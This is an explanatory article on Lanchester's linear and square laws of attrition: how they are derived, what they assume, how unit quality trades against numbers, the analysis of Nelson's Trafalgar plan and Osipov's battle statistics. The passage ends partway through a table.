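# Lanchester's linear and square laws and the trade-off between numbers and quality

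## The two laws and how they are derived

Lanchester's laws are two mathematical rules for how opposing forces wear each other down. Each comes from a pair of equations for the rates at which the two sides lose fighters, and shows how much better the members of a small force must be to hold their own against a larger one. A force with half the numbers needs fighters twice as good under the linear law and four times as good under the square law. Which law applies depends mostly on whether the larger force can use all its weapons at once.

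The laws are named after F. W. Lanchester, a British engineer who arrived at them while working out how aircraft would change warfare. His article on the square law appeared in the magazine *Engineering* on 2 October 1914, and he reprinted it as a chapter of *Aircraft in Warfare* (Lanchester, 1916). Osipov (1915) published the same equations in *The Influence of the Numerical Strength of Engaged Forces in Their Casualties*, which appeared in a Russian military journal between June and October 1915. His English translators, Robert Helmbold and Allan Rehm, could find nothing about him, including his first name, but judge that he had not seen Lanchester's work.

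Two American naval officers derived the square law before Lanchester. J. V. Chase used calculus in a 1902 staff paper, which stayed secret until 1972. Bradley Fiske reached the result without calculus in a 1905 prize essay, by tabulating successive salvos between two fleets. *The Fiske Model of Warfare*, a 1962 letter to the journal *Operations Research*, pointed out that his essay came about ten years before Lanchester's book. MacKay, Price and Wood (2016), in *Weight of Shell Must Tell*, also credit a French naval officer, Baudry, with discovering the law independently.

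A unit is one fighter that can destroy and be destroyed, such as a soldier, a ship, an aircraft, an ant or a machine under AI control. In the equations, *A* and *B* are the numbers of units each side has at a given moment. The kill rate *a* is the number of enemy units that one unit of side A destroys per unit of time, and *b* is the same rate for side B. The quality ratio is one kill rate divided by the other, and it reflects both how well a unit attacks and how hard it is to destroy.

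### The square law

Osipov began with a numerical example in which 1,000 riflemen face 800 equally good ones. Each man on either side puts 0.04 of an enemy out of action per unit of time, or one enemy every 25 units. In the first interval the larger side loses 32 men and the smaller side 40. That leaves 968 against 760, and in the next interval the losses are 30 and 39. After three intervals 909 men face 683, so the larger side's margin has grown from 200 men to 226.

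Shrink the intervals towards zero and the table becomes a pair of differential equations:

dA/dt = −bB

dB/dt = −aA

Side A loses units at a rate equal to the number of enemies shooting times the kill rate of each. This rate does not depend on how many units A has, because the fire is aimed. Each shooter picks a live target, shoots at it, and then moves on to another, so a large group of targets is no easier to hit than a small one.

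To find out who wins, divide the first equation by the second. Time drops out:

dA/dB = bB / aA

Multiply across to put each side's numbers with its own kill rate:

aA dA = bB dB

Integrate, and clear the factor of one half that appears on both sides:

aA² − bB² = constant

The left-hand side stays constant throughout the battle, and its sign determines the winner. Suppose it is positive. If side A fell to zero, the expression would equal −bB², which cannot be positive, so only side B can fall to zero. MacKay (2005) points out in *Lanchester combat models* that this shows which side cannot lose, but a strict proof that the other side does reach zero requires the solutions over time. Osipov had already found these solutions in terms of hyperbolic sines and cosines.

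The solutions are valid only until one side's numbers reach zero. Cangiotti, Capolli and Sensi (2021) plot them past that point in *A Generalization of Lanchester's Model of Warfare*, and the losing side's numbers turn negative while the winner's begin to grow.

The quantities aA² and bB² are the two sides' fighting strengths. When they are equal, the sides are at parity and shrink towards zero together. Otherwise, the constant gives the number of survivors on the winning side. If side A wins, it keeps the square root of A² − (b/a)B², where A and B are the starting numbers. Osipov's 1,000 riflemen destroy the 800 and have 600 left. Lanchester illustrated the case of equal quality with two squares, each with edges proportional to one side's numbers. In any short interval the two squares lose the same area, so the difference between their areas never changes.

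### The linear law, from duels and from unaimed fire

Lanchester contrasted his square law with older combat by sword and shield. In that kind of fighting, he argued, one man ordinarily faced one man. A general who massed twice as many soldiers at some point of the field could not get twice as many into the fighting line, and the extra men had to wait behind it. If 1,000 men fight 1,000 equally capable men this way, the first side gains nothing by attacking half of the enemy first. It loses about 500 men in destroying those 500, and then faces the other 500 with equal numbers.

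In equations, let n duels be under way at any moment, with *a* and *b* now counting kills per unit of time by a unit that is in a duel. Side A loses bn units per unit of time and side B loses an. Dividing one by the other removes n:

dA/dB = b/a

which gives, after integration,

aA − bB = constant

The width of the front, and so the number of duels, affects only how long the battle lasts. Lanchester noted a small exception near the end, when the last few men on the losing side each face more than one enemy.

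Unaimed fire leads to the same place by another road. Suppose that each side shells an area where it knows the enemy to be but cannot see individual targets. The more units the area holds, the better the chance that a shell hits one of them. Losses now depend on the number of shooters and on the number of targets:

dA/dt = −bAB

dB/dt = −aAB

The kill rates here are per enemy unit present as well as per unit of time. Dividing one equation by the other cancels the product AB and again gives dA/dB = b/a, so aA − bB again stays constant. A larger force fires more shells but also gives the enemy more targets, and the two effects offset each other exactly. Fighting strength is then aA for one side and bB for the other. MacKay adds that a force can halve the enemy's kill rate against it by spreading over twice the area.

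Some writers give the two derivations of the linear law separate names. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) has a first linear law for fighting with cold weapons and a second for indirect fire, alongside the square law for direct fire. Both linear laws give the same condition for which side wins. More generally, MacKay states that strength is proportional to numbers whenever the ratio of the two loss rates does not depend on numbers.

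### One battle under both laws

In this example, side A has 1,000 units and side B has 500. Each unit of side B is three times as good as a unit of side A, so b = 3a. For simplicity, a = 1.

| | Strength of side A | Strength of side B | Winner | Units left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square law | 1,000² = 1,000,000 | 3 × 500² = 750,000 | A | 500 |
| Linear law | 1,000 | 3 × 500 = 1,500 | B | about 167 |

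The two rows have the same forces but different winners. Under the square law, side A wins with 500 survivors, the square root of the 250,000 difference in strength. Under the linear law, side B wins by 500, and since each of its units counts for three, it has 500/3, or about 167, left.

Lanchester saw that a commander might therefore want to choose which law applies. His example was 1,200 riflemen against 100 men with machine guns, each gun worth sixteen rifles. At long range, with both sides firing into an area, the riflemen lose sixteen men for every gunner and are beaten. If they advance until each man can be targeted individually, the square law applies. Even if half of them fall on the way, the remaining 600 have a strength of 360,000 against the gunners' 160,000. Lanchester called it "a not altogether expected result" that deadlier weapons could make it imperative to get closer to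 them.

### What the square law assumes

The square law requires every unit on both sides to be in the fight. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) describes this as mutual exposure, with each unit able to target the enemy directly. This condition matters a great deal. If the 500 better units of the example meet the 1,000 in two successive halves, they destroy the first half with 408 units left, then the second with 289 left. The larger side began with the same numbers and quality as before, but could not use all its units at once. MacKay works through a case with the same ratios and draws the traditional moral that a commander should almost never divide his forces.

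Size alone can have a similar effect. Osipov conceded that when one line is much longer than the other, the men on its flanks have nobody in front of them. *On a stochastic version of Lanchester's model of combat* (2019) builds this crowding into the equations. The damage a side does per unit of time rises in proportion to its numbers while they are small and levels off when they are large. In that model, small forces follow the square law, very large ones follow the linear law, and those in between follow a mixture of the two.

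The square law also assumes that units shift fire at once from dead targets to live ones and spend no time searching, so each unit kills as fast when ten enemies remain as when a thousand do. MacKay doubts that this holds when a few very good units face a large crowd, because the larger side struggles to find targets and most of its units contribute nothing, while the smaller side finds targets easily. In his equations for this opening phase, the larger side's kills depend on how many targets the smaller side offers, not on how many shooters the larger side has. The smaller side then does better in the early fighting if it would clearly win under the linear law, even if it would be annihilated under the square law. As the crowd thins, the ordinary equations apply again, and the smaller side may still lose.

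The derivation assumes that all units on a side are alike. For a mixed force, MacKay shows that the right measure of its strength is the total number of units squared, times their average kill rate, provided that the enemy spreads its fire evenly over the types. Lanchester instead took the square root of each unit's individual strength, added these up and squared the total. For 50 units with a kill rate of 1 and 50 with a kill rate of 9, MacKay's measure gives 50,000 and Lanchester's gives 40,000, a large enough difference to change the predicted winner of a close battle.

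The differential equations also treat losses as continuous, so a force can lose a third of a soldier, while real forces lose whole soldiers, sometimes several at once. Lanchester acknowledged that a law based on averages does not hold rigidly when numbers are small. The approximation causes little error when there are many units and kill rates are low. MacKay replaces the continuous flow with discrete rounds of fire and finds that each round multiplies the supposedly constant difference in strengths by 1 − ab, which is just below one and so does not change the sign of the difference. With a = 0.01 and b = 0.03 per round, the difference shrinks by 0.03 per cent each time. The approximation is less reliable for a handful of ships exchanging missiles, any one of which can sink its target.

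Finally, both laws assume that the two sides fight until one has nothing left and that nobody arrives or leaves during the battle. Osipov knew that real battles seldom go so far, and supposed that a side gives up once it has lost about a fifth of its strength. If both sides have the same breaking point, the predicted winner does not change, because the side with the greater fighting strength always loses the smaller share of its force. In the example under the square law, side B has lost a fifth of its units when side A has lost about 15 per cent. Unequal breaking points can change the winner. If side A gives up after losing a tenth of its units, it does so while side B, which has lost under 14 per cent, is still fighting, and the square law predicts the wrong winner even if the kill rates are correct.

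### Telling the laws apart by the exchange ratio

These conditions are hard to check from the record of a battle. Losses are easier to come by, and the two laws make different predictions about them. The exchange ratio is the number of units that one side loses for each unit lost by the other. For side A's losses per loss on side B, it is the quantity dA/dB that appeared in both derivations:

square law: (b/a) × (B/A)

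linear law: b/a

The exchange ratio depends only on quality under the linear law, but under the square law it also depends on relative numbers, shifting in favour of the side with more units.

Under the linear law, side A loses three units for every one it destroys throughout the battle of 1,000 against 500. Under the square law, it starts by losing 1.5 units for every one it destroys. When side B is down to 250 units, side A has about 661 and the ratio has fallen to 1.13. The ratio approaches zero as side B is wiped out, and each side loses 500 units in total.

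For a complete engagement the square law has a convenient form. Write A₀ and B₀ for the numbers at the start and A₁ and B₁ for those at the end. Since aA² − bB² has the same value at both moments, a little factoring gives

(A₀ − A₁) / (B₀ − B₁) = (b/a) × (B₀ + B₁) / (A₀ + A₁)

The overall exchange ratio is the quality ratio times the ratio of the two sides' average numbers. Each side's average is the mean of its opening and closing counts, so the calculation requires no intermediate counts.

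A single battle cannot show which law applies. If 1,000 units meet 500 and each side loses 500, the result fits the square law if the smaller side's units are three times as effective, but it also fits the linear law if the units are equal in quality. Distinguishing the laws requires several engagements between the same kinds of unit at different odds. Doubling a side's relative numbers halves its losses per kill under the square law but leaves them unchanged under the linear law. This test assumes that quality stays constant across engagements, which is a strong assumption for real armies because the better-supplied or better-led side may also be the one with greater numbers.

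### The general form and the numbers exponent

Nothing forces a real battle to obey one law or the other. In 1995 J. Bracken, studying the Ardennes campaign of the Second World War, proposed equations that include both, which MacKay sets out:

dA/dt = −bBᵖA^q

dB/dt = −aAᵖB^q

A side's losses scale with the enemy's numbers to the power p and with its own numbers to the power q. Dividing and integrating as before yields a constant difference of strengths,

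aAᵏ − bBᵏ = constant, with k = 1 + p − q

for any k above zero. The number k is the numbers exponent: N times the numbers offset Nᵏ times the quality. Aimed fire has p = 1 and q = 0, so k = 2. Unaimed fire has p = q = 1, so k = 1, and duels, where p and q are both zero, give 1 as well. MacKay's note prints 0 for the unaimed case, but his own formula gives 1. The letters also vary between authors. In *Modeling Competitive Dynamics with Heterogeneous Lanchester Equations* (2019), p and q change places, and the square law appears as p = 0, q = 1.

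With k = 1.5, halfway between the linear and square laws, doubling the numbers offsets about 2.8 times the quality. A value below 1 would mean that quality counts for more than numbers, and that the larger side suffers a worse exchange ratio as its advantage in numbers grows. The exchange ratio is (b/a) × (B/A)ᵏ⁻¹, so if the exchange ratios of many comparable engagements are plotted against B/A on logarithmic scales, they should fall on a straight line with slope k − 1, which is flat for the linear law and rises at 45 degrees for the square law. MacKay cautions that fitting p and q to data means giving up a model built on clear assumptions, and that fits to historical battles have produced enormously varied values.

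## What "quality" means, and why doubling numbers offsets four times as much of it

Under aimed fire, a side that doubles its numbers gains in two ways. Twice as many units are shooting, so the enemy loses units twice as fast. The enemy's fire is also spread over twice as many targets, so each unit lasts twice as long on average. The side therefore fires twice as much for twice as long and does four times the damage. If it doubles each unit's kill rate instead, it gets the extra fire, but its units die as quickly as before. The kill rate has to rise fourfold to match the effect of doubling numbers.

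### Lanchester's machine-gunners

Lanchester illustrated this with a machine-gunner who can do as much damage to a target in a given time as sixteen riflemen. He asked how many such gunners could replace a battalion of 1,000 riflemen.

About 63 gunners (1,000 ÷ 16) would match the battalion's fire when the battle began, but their fighting strength would be far lower. The enemy would have 63 men to shoot at instead of 1,000, so each gunner would last about a sixteenth as long as a rifleman, and each loss would remove the fire of 16 rifles. The fighting strength of the 63 is 16 × 63², or about 63,500, against the battalion's 1,000,000. Since 63,500 is about 252², the gunners could hold their own against only about 252 riflemen.

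Lanchester's answer was 250 gunners, which Watkins calculates in *Lanchester's Theory of Warfare* as 1,000 divided by the square root of 16. The enemy aims at each of the 250 gunners the fire it would have spread over four riflemen. Each gunner therefore lasts a quarter as long as a rifleman would, but he has sixteen times the effect per minute, so he does the work of four riflemen.

The reasoning depends on aimed fire, and Lanchester compared the conditions to the sniping of the Boer War. Under unaimed fire, each gunner is worth closer to sixteen riflemen, so 63 gunners would be nearly enough.

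Lanchester called two forces equal in strength if their losses leave the proportion between their numbers unchanged. In his example, 500 men with magazine rifles fight 1,000 men with single-shot breech-loaders, and the first side loses 100 men while the second loses 200. Each side has lost a fifth of its force, so the two are equal. The 500 have killed twice as many men with half as many rifles, so their kill rate per man is four times as high.

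In *Numerical Determination of the Parity-Condition Parameter for Lanchester-Type Equations of Modern Warfare*, Taylor and Brown give the general result that a side wins a fight to the finish if its advantage in numbers is greater than the square root of the enemy's advantage in kill rate. The kill rates affect the outcome only through their ratio, so if both sides' weapons become ten times as deadly, the battle ends sooner, but with the same winner and the same number of survivors. The number of ordinary units that one better unit can replace is therefore the square root of the quality ratio, which is four for the machine-gunner.

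### Attack and toughness

Each kill rate combines what Davis (1995), in *Aggregation, Disaggregation, and the 3:1 Rule in Ground Combat*, a study for the research organisation RAND, calls the lethality of the shooters and the vulnerability of the targets. To separate the two, let a unit's attack be the damage it does per unit of time, and its toughness the damage it takes to destroy it. Toughness in this sense covers armour and also anything that makes a unit hard to hit, such as speed or concealment. Then

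a = attack of A / toughness of B

b = attack of B / toughness of A

Put these into the two fighting strengths, aA² and bB², and multiply both by the toughness of A and the toughness of B. The comparison that decides the battle becomes

attack of A × toughness of A × A²

against

attack of B × toughness of B × B²

Each line now contains only one side's own properties. Attack and toughness count equally, and neither has a square. This gives the following values for a better unit fighting ordinary ones, whose attack and toughness are both 1:

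| Better unit | Attack | Toughness | Quality ratio | Ordinary units it replaces, square law | Ordinary units it replaces, linear law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-gunner | 16 | 1 | 16 | 4 | 16 |
| Better weapon only | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Better armour only | 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Better at both | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

Under the square law, a unit that is twice as good at attacking and twice as good at surviving is worth exactly two ordinary units. Its quality ratio is 4, because each improvement doubles the ratio. The rule that half the numbers need four times the quality refers to this ratio, though it is easy to misread as requiring units four times as good in every respect. Units have to be four times as good at attacking or surviving only if the other stays the same.

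The same unit does better in duels than when everyone fights at once. It kills an ordinary opponent in half the usual time and can take twice the usual damage, so each duel uses up a quarter of the damage it can take. A hundred such units are an even match for 400 ordinary ones in one-on-one duels, but for only 200 when everyone fights at once.

Lanchester knew that a warship's value depended on its armour as well as its guns, but for battle fleets he accepted a measure of firepower alone, the weight of shot a ship could fire per minute. He restricted this measure to ships with similar armour and guns of similar calibre and range. Such ships are nearly equally tough, so toughness cancels out of the comparison. He also saw that one ship might be stronger than another at long range but weaker at short range, in which case its relative quality has no single value.

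Taylor and Brown deal with this problem by letting kill rates vary during the battle. In one of their cases, attackers advance at constant speed on a fixed position. Each side's kill rate is zero beyond its weapon's maximum range and rises as the distance shrinks. Unless the ratio of the two kill rates stays fixed, the simple difference of squares is no longer constant, and finding the force that would bring both sides to parity takes a numerical calculation covering the whole approach.

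Quality also depends on where a unit fights. An old rule of thumb is that attackers need three times the defenders' numbers to break even against a prepared position. Davis points out that, under the square law, this means each defender kills at nine times the rate of each attacker. Identical soldiers could produce this ratio if cover cut the defenders' losses to a third and an exposed approach tripled the attackers' losses. Davis limits the rule to frontal attacks on good defensive ground where both sides are equally competent. In mobile warfare, where the defender has no such position, he puts the break-even point of a local battle at equal numbers.

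### Working back from losses

Weapon specifications leave out much of what determines a force's quality. Lanchester thought that training and morale could not be put into an equation, just as the quality of wine could not be estimated from its weight. But the losses in a real battle reflect all of these factors, so if the square law holds, we can infer the ratio of the two sides' quality from their losses.

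To do so, rearrange the square law's formula for the exchange ratio:

b/a = (A's losses / B's losses) × (A's average numbers / B's average numbers)

As before, each average is the mean of a side's opening and closing counts. Suppose that side A begins with 1,000 units and ends with 700, while side B begins with 400 and ends with 200. Side B has destroyed 300 units and lost 200, a ratio of 1.5 to 1. Side A had 850 units on average and side B had 300. Multiplying 1.5 by 850/300 gives a quality ratio of 4.25 in side B's favor. The loss ratio alone understates the quality of side B's units because they were heavily outnumbered. Units only 1.5 times as good as the enemy's would have done much worse in the same position.

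A raw kill ratio can also overstate the larger side's quality. When Osipov's 1,000 riflemen wipe out 800 equally good ones, they lose 400 men, so they kill two for every one they lose. Their average number over the battle is 800, against 400 for the enemy. This two-to-one advantage in numbers accounts for all of the kill ratio, so the corrected quality ratio is 1.

A quality ratio always combines attack and toughness, so a ratio of 4.25 could come from better weapons, better protection or both. Timing the battle would give the two kill rates separately, but each rate still depends on one side's attack and the other's toughness. Separating attack from toughness takes other evidence, such as how many hits a unit survives.

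A more serious difficulty is that the correction assumes the square law. Under the linear law, the raw ratio of 1.5 would already be the quality ratio. *Lanchester's Square Law in Theory and Practice* (Johnson, 1989) reports Herbert Weiss's analysis of American Civil War battles, in which the larger side had the better casualty ratio in small battles, as the square law predicts. In battles with more than 15,000 troops on each side, the larger side had the worse ratio, because each side tended to lose men in proportion to its own numbers, whatever the enemy's strength. Multiplying by relative numbers in such battles would exaggerate the smaller side's quality.

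Inferring quality from a break-even point carries a similar risk. RAND's theatre-level models at the time of Davis's study used a numbers exponent of about 1.6, based on loose fits to history and approximate theory. With that exponent, a three-to-one break-even point implies a quality ratio of about 5.8, instead of the 9 implied by the square law. The scale of the battle also matters. Davis calculates that attackers who need three to one in each sector typically need only about 1.5 to one across a theatre with several sectors, because they can mass their forces in a few of them. Squaring the theatre-wide figure would give a quality ratio of 2.25, a quarter of the true value in each sector.

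### What counts as one unit

The units in these calculations can be soldiers, sections or platoons, and MacKay shows that the choice does not change the predicted outcome. If one side is counted in groups of N soldiers, it has 1/N as many units. Each unit kills N times as fast as a single soldier and takes the enemy N times as long to destroy. Both sides' fighting strengths are therefore divided by N, and their ratio stays the same.

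For example, we can count Osipov's larger force in sections of ten. The 1,000 riflemen become 100 sections, each with a kill rate of 0.4 instead of the single rifleman's 0.04. The 800 enemy riflemen are still counted singly, and each destroys sections at a rate of 0.004. The fighting strengths fall from 40,000 and 25,600 to 4,000 and 2,560. The larger side wins with 60 sections left, which are the same 600 men as before.

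A section of ten has ten times the attack and ten times the toughness of one soldier, so counting it as a single unit raises the quality ratio from 1 to 100, although the section is worth ten soldiers. A quality ratio therefore means little unless the unit is specified. The machine-gunner is a different case because he has the attack of sixteen riflemen but the toughness of one.

MacKay adds that soldiers may gain by fighting as a group. In hand-to-hand combat, men in a cluster can guard each other's backs, which makes a group of N more than N times as hard to destroy as one man. Regrouping then describes a real change in quality. The opposite happens when one hit can destroy the whole group. A section in an armoured carrier is safer from rifle fire, but it has joined a battle between vehicles and faces different weapons.

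Support troops raise a further problem because they do not fight but make fighters more effective. MacKay considers a force that can assign its members to either role. If a fighter's kill rate is proportional to the number of supporters per fighter, fighting strength is greatest when half the force is in support. If 10 per cent more support per fighter adds only about 5 per cent to the kill rate, the best share in support is a quarter. An army that moves people into support trades numbers for quality, and counting everyone on one side but only the front line on the other misjudges both numbers and quality.

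### Mixed forces

MacKay's measure for mixed forces is the total number squared times the average kill rate. It assumes that the enemy spreads its fire evenly and that all units are equally easy to destroy. Each kind of unit then loses the same fraction in any interval, so the mixture, and therefore the average kill rate, stays constant. MacKay credits John Lepingwell with pointing out in 1987 that Lanchester's own rule for mixed forces was wrong.

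Lanchester's rule fails when the machine-gunners fight alongside riflemen. A force of 100 gunners and 100 riflemen has an average kill rate 8.5 times a rifleman's, so its strength is 8.5 × 200², or 340,000. Under Lanchester's rule, each gunner counts as four riflemen, so the force would equal 500 riflemen and have a strength of only 250,000. A gunner is worth four riflemen when gunners fight alone and draw all the fire. In the mixed force, half the fire is aimed at the riflemen, so the gunners live longer.

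For the same reason, even decoys would help. A hundred gunners alone have a strength of 160,000. Adding 100 dummies that the enemy cannot tell from gunners would spread the enemy's fire and double the strength to 320,000, the same gain as doubling the gunners' kill rate.

The benefit depends on the enemy not choosing its targets. If the enemy can recognise the gunners and shoot them first, it needs a strength of 180,000 to destroy them while the riflemen keep firing, and another 10,000 to destroy the riflemen afterwards. The mixed force is then worth 190,000, well below both MacKay's figure and Lanchester's.

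### Counting quality twice

Military planners often avoid these complications by giving each type of weapon a score and adding up the scores. *On weapons scores and force strengths* (1995) describes this as the basis of virtually all numerical comparisons between opposing forces. This causes problems when an analyst uses the total score as the number of units in the square law.

MacKay gives an example from military teaching. A force has 1,000 soldiers and 20 tanks, and each tank has a "fighting power" of 30. The tanks count as 600 soldiers, so the force counts as 1,600 soldiers and its strength is 1,600², or 2,560,000. But the enemy has only 1,020 targets. If a tank kills at 30 times a soldier's rate, and the other conditions for MacKay's rule hold, the correct strength is 1,020 × 1,600, or 1,632,000, and the score method overstates it by 57 per cent.

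Two articles in the same 1987 issue of the journal *International Security* criticised such uses of the law: Lepingwell's *The Laws of Combat? Lanchester Reexamined* and Thomas Homer-Dixon's *A Common Misapplication of the Lanchester Square Law*. Both Davis and MacKay cite them on this point. The total score is the average quality times the number of units. Squaring the total therefore squares the quality as well:

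(quality × numbers)² = quality² × numbers²

In the square law, strength is quality × numbers², but the method squares quality as well. Applied to Lanchester's battalion, it would give 63 gunners the same strength as 1,000 riflemen, which he had shown to be wrong. The method always overstates the relative strength of the side with fewer, better units.

Adding up scores can correctly measure how fast a side is destroying the enemy at a given moment. *Comparing Force Ratios to Casualty Exchange Ratios* (Lawrence, 2009) traces one casualty rule to a 1958 US Army manual, which set losses in inverse ratio to the two sides' "combat power". If combat power means kill rate times numbers, this is the exchange ratio of the square law, bB/aA. Such a score does not measure how long a side can keep destroying the enemy, which depends on how many of its units the enemy must destroy.

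Another kind of score can be multiplied by the number of units before squaring. If a tank has thirty times a soldier's attack and thirty times his toughness, and draws thirty times the fire, it is equivalent to thirty soldiers grouped into one unit. By MacKay's regrouping result, 20 such tanks do count as 600 soldiers. Whether to square a score depends on whether it measures a weapon's firepower or the number of ordinary units the weapon can replace in battle, and a table of scores may not make this clear.

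Similar problems arise when weapon scores are used in other formulas. The Dupuy Institute's *Scoring Weapons And Aggregation In Trevor Dupuy’s Combat Models* (2018) cautions against combining them with historical casualty curves based on a different measure of combat potential. Dupuy, an American military historian, tried to use results from his own scoring model to revise the square law. *A note on Dupuy's QJM and new square law* (2003) concludes that his version is not a valid model of attrition.

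Davis considers it mathematically cleaner to leave the numbers as plain counts and put quality into the kill rates. Models that use adjusted scores instead, including two of RAND's, must calibrate those scores so that losses match what adjusted kill rates would have produced. They must also track the unadjusted forces separately, because the two sides' relative loss rates differ between adjusted and unadjusted forces.

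## Trafalgar and Osipov's battles

Lanchester analysed Nelson's plan for the Battle of Trafalgar and found that it fitted the square law closely. Osipov compared the sizes of the armies with their losses in 38 land battles and found that numbers mattered less than the square law predicts.

### Nelson's plan

Sailing fleets had traditionally fought in two parallel lines, ship against ship. Nelson abandoned this arrangement in his *Memorandum* of 9 October 1805, written off Cadiz twelve days before Trafalgar. He expected to have 40 ships and thought that forming so many into a line would take too long to allow a decisive battle.

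The enemy was a combined French and Spanish fleet, which Nelson expected to number 46. In Lanchester's account of the plan, two columns of 16 British ships would cut through the enemy's line, one near the centre and the other about twelve ships from the rear, and together overwhelm the rear half. A third column of eight would attack just ahead of the centre to stop the front half from coming to help. Lanchester counted each half as 23 ships and treated all ships as equal in quality, so he could compare the two sides by adding up squares:

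| | British strength | French and Spanish strength |
|---|---|---|
| One battle between whole fleets | 40² = 1,600 | 46² = 2,116 |
| Nelson's plan | 32² + 8² = 1,088 | 23² + 23² = 1,058 |

In a single battle, the larger fleet wins with about 23 ships left, the square root of 516. Under Nelson's plan, the British win with five or six left. Their 32 ships destroy the rear half of the enemy fleet and have about 22 left. Meanwhile, the front half sinks the column of eight but loses one or two ships. The 22 British ships then narrowly beat the rest of the front half. Dividing the fleets reduces British fighting strength by about a third and the enemy's by half, which is the largest reduction that splitting a fleet in two can cause.

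Lanchester was struck by Nelson's figure of 32 ships because, under the square law, a fleet needs 23 × √2 ships, or about 32.5, to have twice the fighting strength of 23. He suggested that Nelson, if he did not know the square law, "must have had some equivalent basis" for his figures.

A note in the margin of the memorandum weakens this suggestion. According to the note, as printed in *Nelson's Letters and Dispatches*, the British should be a quarter superior to the enemy ships cut off, but 32 ships against 23 is a superiority of 39 per cent. A quarter more than 23 is only 29 ships, which would have about 18 left to face the other half after defeating the first. If 32 ships instead cut off about 26 of the enemy, they would have the superiority of a quarter and leave 20 enemy ships. The sums of squares would then be 1,088 for the British and 1,076 for the enemy, so the plan would still just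 work, but without the close match to √2.

The sums also leave out timing. By the square law's equations, the 23 enemy ships in front would destroy the British column of eight in about 40 per cent of the time that the other 32 British ships need to destroy the rear half. By then the 32 would be down to about 26, while the enemy would have 13 ships still fighting in the rear and 22 free to join them. If those 22 arrived at once, the British would lose. The plan therefore relied on sailing ships being slow. Lanchester notes that the leading ships could take hours to turn back, and that in light winds their crews sometimes had to help them round with rowing boats.

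### Defeating a larger force in parts

MacKay gives the general rule. Suppose that side A has to fight in N equal parts, one after another, against the whole of side B. Each part has A/N units and a fighting strength of a(A/N)². Adding up the N parts gives

N × a(A/N)² = aA²/N

so splitting a force into N parts divides its fighting strength by N. The 500 better units of the earlier example, which beat the 1,000 in two halves with 289 left, would have 408 left against four successive quarters and 465 against ten successive tenths.

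The rule also shows how many parts a smaller force must divide its enemy into to reach parity. Against an enemy four times as strong, such as an equally good force with twice the numbers, it must fight four equal parts one at a time. Lanchester extended the idea to reinforcements arriving in a stream of tiny detachments. However many men they contain in total, they add almost nothing to the army's strength, because the enemy destroys each detachment with almost no losses. He limited this conclusion to open ground, since a small force that has dug in can prevent a larger one from using all its weapons.

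Osipov showed that defeating an enemy in parts gives an advantage even when nobody fights to the last man. In his example, 3,000 riflemen meet three groups of 1,000 in turn and fight each until it has lost a fifth of its men. The 3,000 lose 205 men in all and the enemy loses 600. In another example, each side has 4,000 men and the enemy has split in half. If the first side sends 3,500 men against one half and 500 against the other, and each fight ends when the weaker side has lost a fifth, it loses 329 men to the enemy's 425. Nelson's arrangement was similar, with a large force to win one fight and a small one to occupy the rest of the enemy.

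Dividing an army does it no harm if the enemy divides in the same way. MacKay points out that if both armies split in half and fight two identical battles at once, the result is the same as in a single battle. Under the linear law, as in Lanchester's duels, an army gains no advantage even by fighting the enemy's parts one after another.

### What Trafalgar can show

At Trafalgar, 27 British ships met 33 French and Spanish ones. The British attacked in two columns instead of the planned three, and the wind was so light that the leading French and Spanish ships could not get back in time to help. The French and Spanish lost 18 ships and had 4,395 men killed. The British lost no ships and had 458 men killed.

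This result is far more one-sided than the calculation. If 27 ships destroy two halves of a fleet of 33 in turn, and all ships are equally good, the square law leaves about 14 of the 27. The British crews evidently fought much better, and we cannot use the law to separate that advantage from the effect of the plan. Lanchester doubted that superior seamanship and gunnery would have saved the British in a traditional battle of parallel lines. Under the square law, they would have needed a quality ratio of about 1.5 to match the larger fleet, and given the losses, they may well have had it.

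Admirals also saw the value of concentration without needing the square law. Lanchester traces the tactic to the British admiral Rodney, who cut through a French line in 1782, by accident or intention, and won decisively. Before Trafalgar, the French commander Villeneuve warned his staff that Nelson would try to break their line and overpower the ships he cut off. Concentration helps whenever the exponent on numbers is above 1, so its success cannot show that the exponent is 2. Lanchester considered Nelson's memorandum more important to study than the battle.

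### Osipov's 38 battles

Osipov also thought that maxims such as defeating the enemy piecemeal supported his theory, but he acknowledged that they would follow from any rule under which the larger side loses fewer men. To find out which rule was right, he listed 38 battles from Austerlitz in 1805 to Mukden in 1905, most of them taken from a Russian military encyclopedia. He left out battles against irregular forces and those in which one side had a fortress or strong entrenchments.

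Osipov measured strength by the number of troops on each army's rolls, because histories seldom recorded how many fought. He counted the killed and wounded as losses and listed prisoners separately. The larger armies had 4,652,000 men in total and lost 603,000, while the smaller ones had 3,363,000 and lost 692,000. The larger side won 28 of the 38 battles but had lower losses in only 21.

Osipov did not expect a formula to fit every battle, since leadership, morale and weapons differed. He hoped these differences would cancel out over many battles. For each battle he took the two armies' strengths and the smaller side's losses, assumed equal quality, and calculated what the larger side should have lost. The square law gave a total of 495,000, which is 108,000 below the actual figure. An approximate version of the law, in which losses are inversely proportional to numbers, gave 523,000.

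Osipov then tried making losses inversely proportional to the square root of numbers, which corresponds to a numbers exponent of 1.5. This gave losses of 599,000, only 4,000 below the true figure. With that exponent and ships of equal quality, Nelson's plan would have narrowed the gap but left the British weaker, with a strength of 204 against 221, compared with 253 against 312 in a single battle.

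The totals agree closely, but the errors in individual battles are large. The larger side lost 16,000 men on average, and the typical error with the exponent of 1.5 is about 8,800 men per battle, only slightly less than the 9,300 under the square law. The new formula mainly removes the square law's tendency to underestimate losses.

Even this tendency could be partly due to chance. Osipov put the probability of such a large shortfall at under 3 per cent, and Helmbold and Rehm, his translators, get almost the same figure with a more modern test. The probability doubles to about 6 per cent if errors of that size in either direction are counted. Osipov did not test the linear law this way. Under that law, equally good armies lose equal numbers, so the larger sides should have lost 692,000 men, 89,000 more than they did. By his method, an error at least that large in either direction would arise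 by chance about 12 per cent of the time. His battles favour an exponent between 1 and 2, but do not firmly rule out either law.

### Why the exponent came out below 2

Osipov noticed that the square law worked well for smaller armies, with up to about 75,000 men on the larger side. The table below compares predicted and actual losses for three sizes of battle, in thousands of men. Osipov gave the square-law and 1.5 figures for the smallest and largest battles, and the other figures are calculated from his list in the same way.

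| Size of larger army | Battles | Larger side's actual losses | Square law | Exponent of 1.5 | Linear law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 75,000 | 15 | 121 | 116 | 144 | 168 |
| 80,000 to 130,000 | 10 | 172 | 108 | 144 | 176 |
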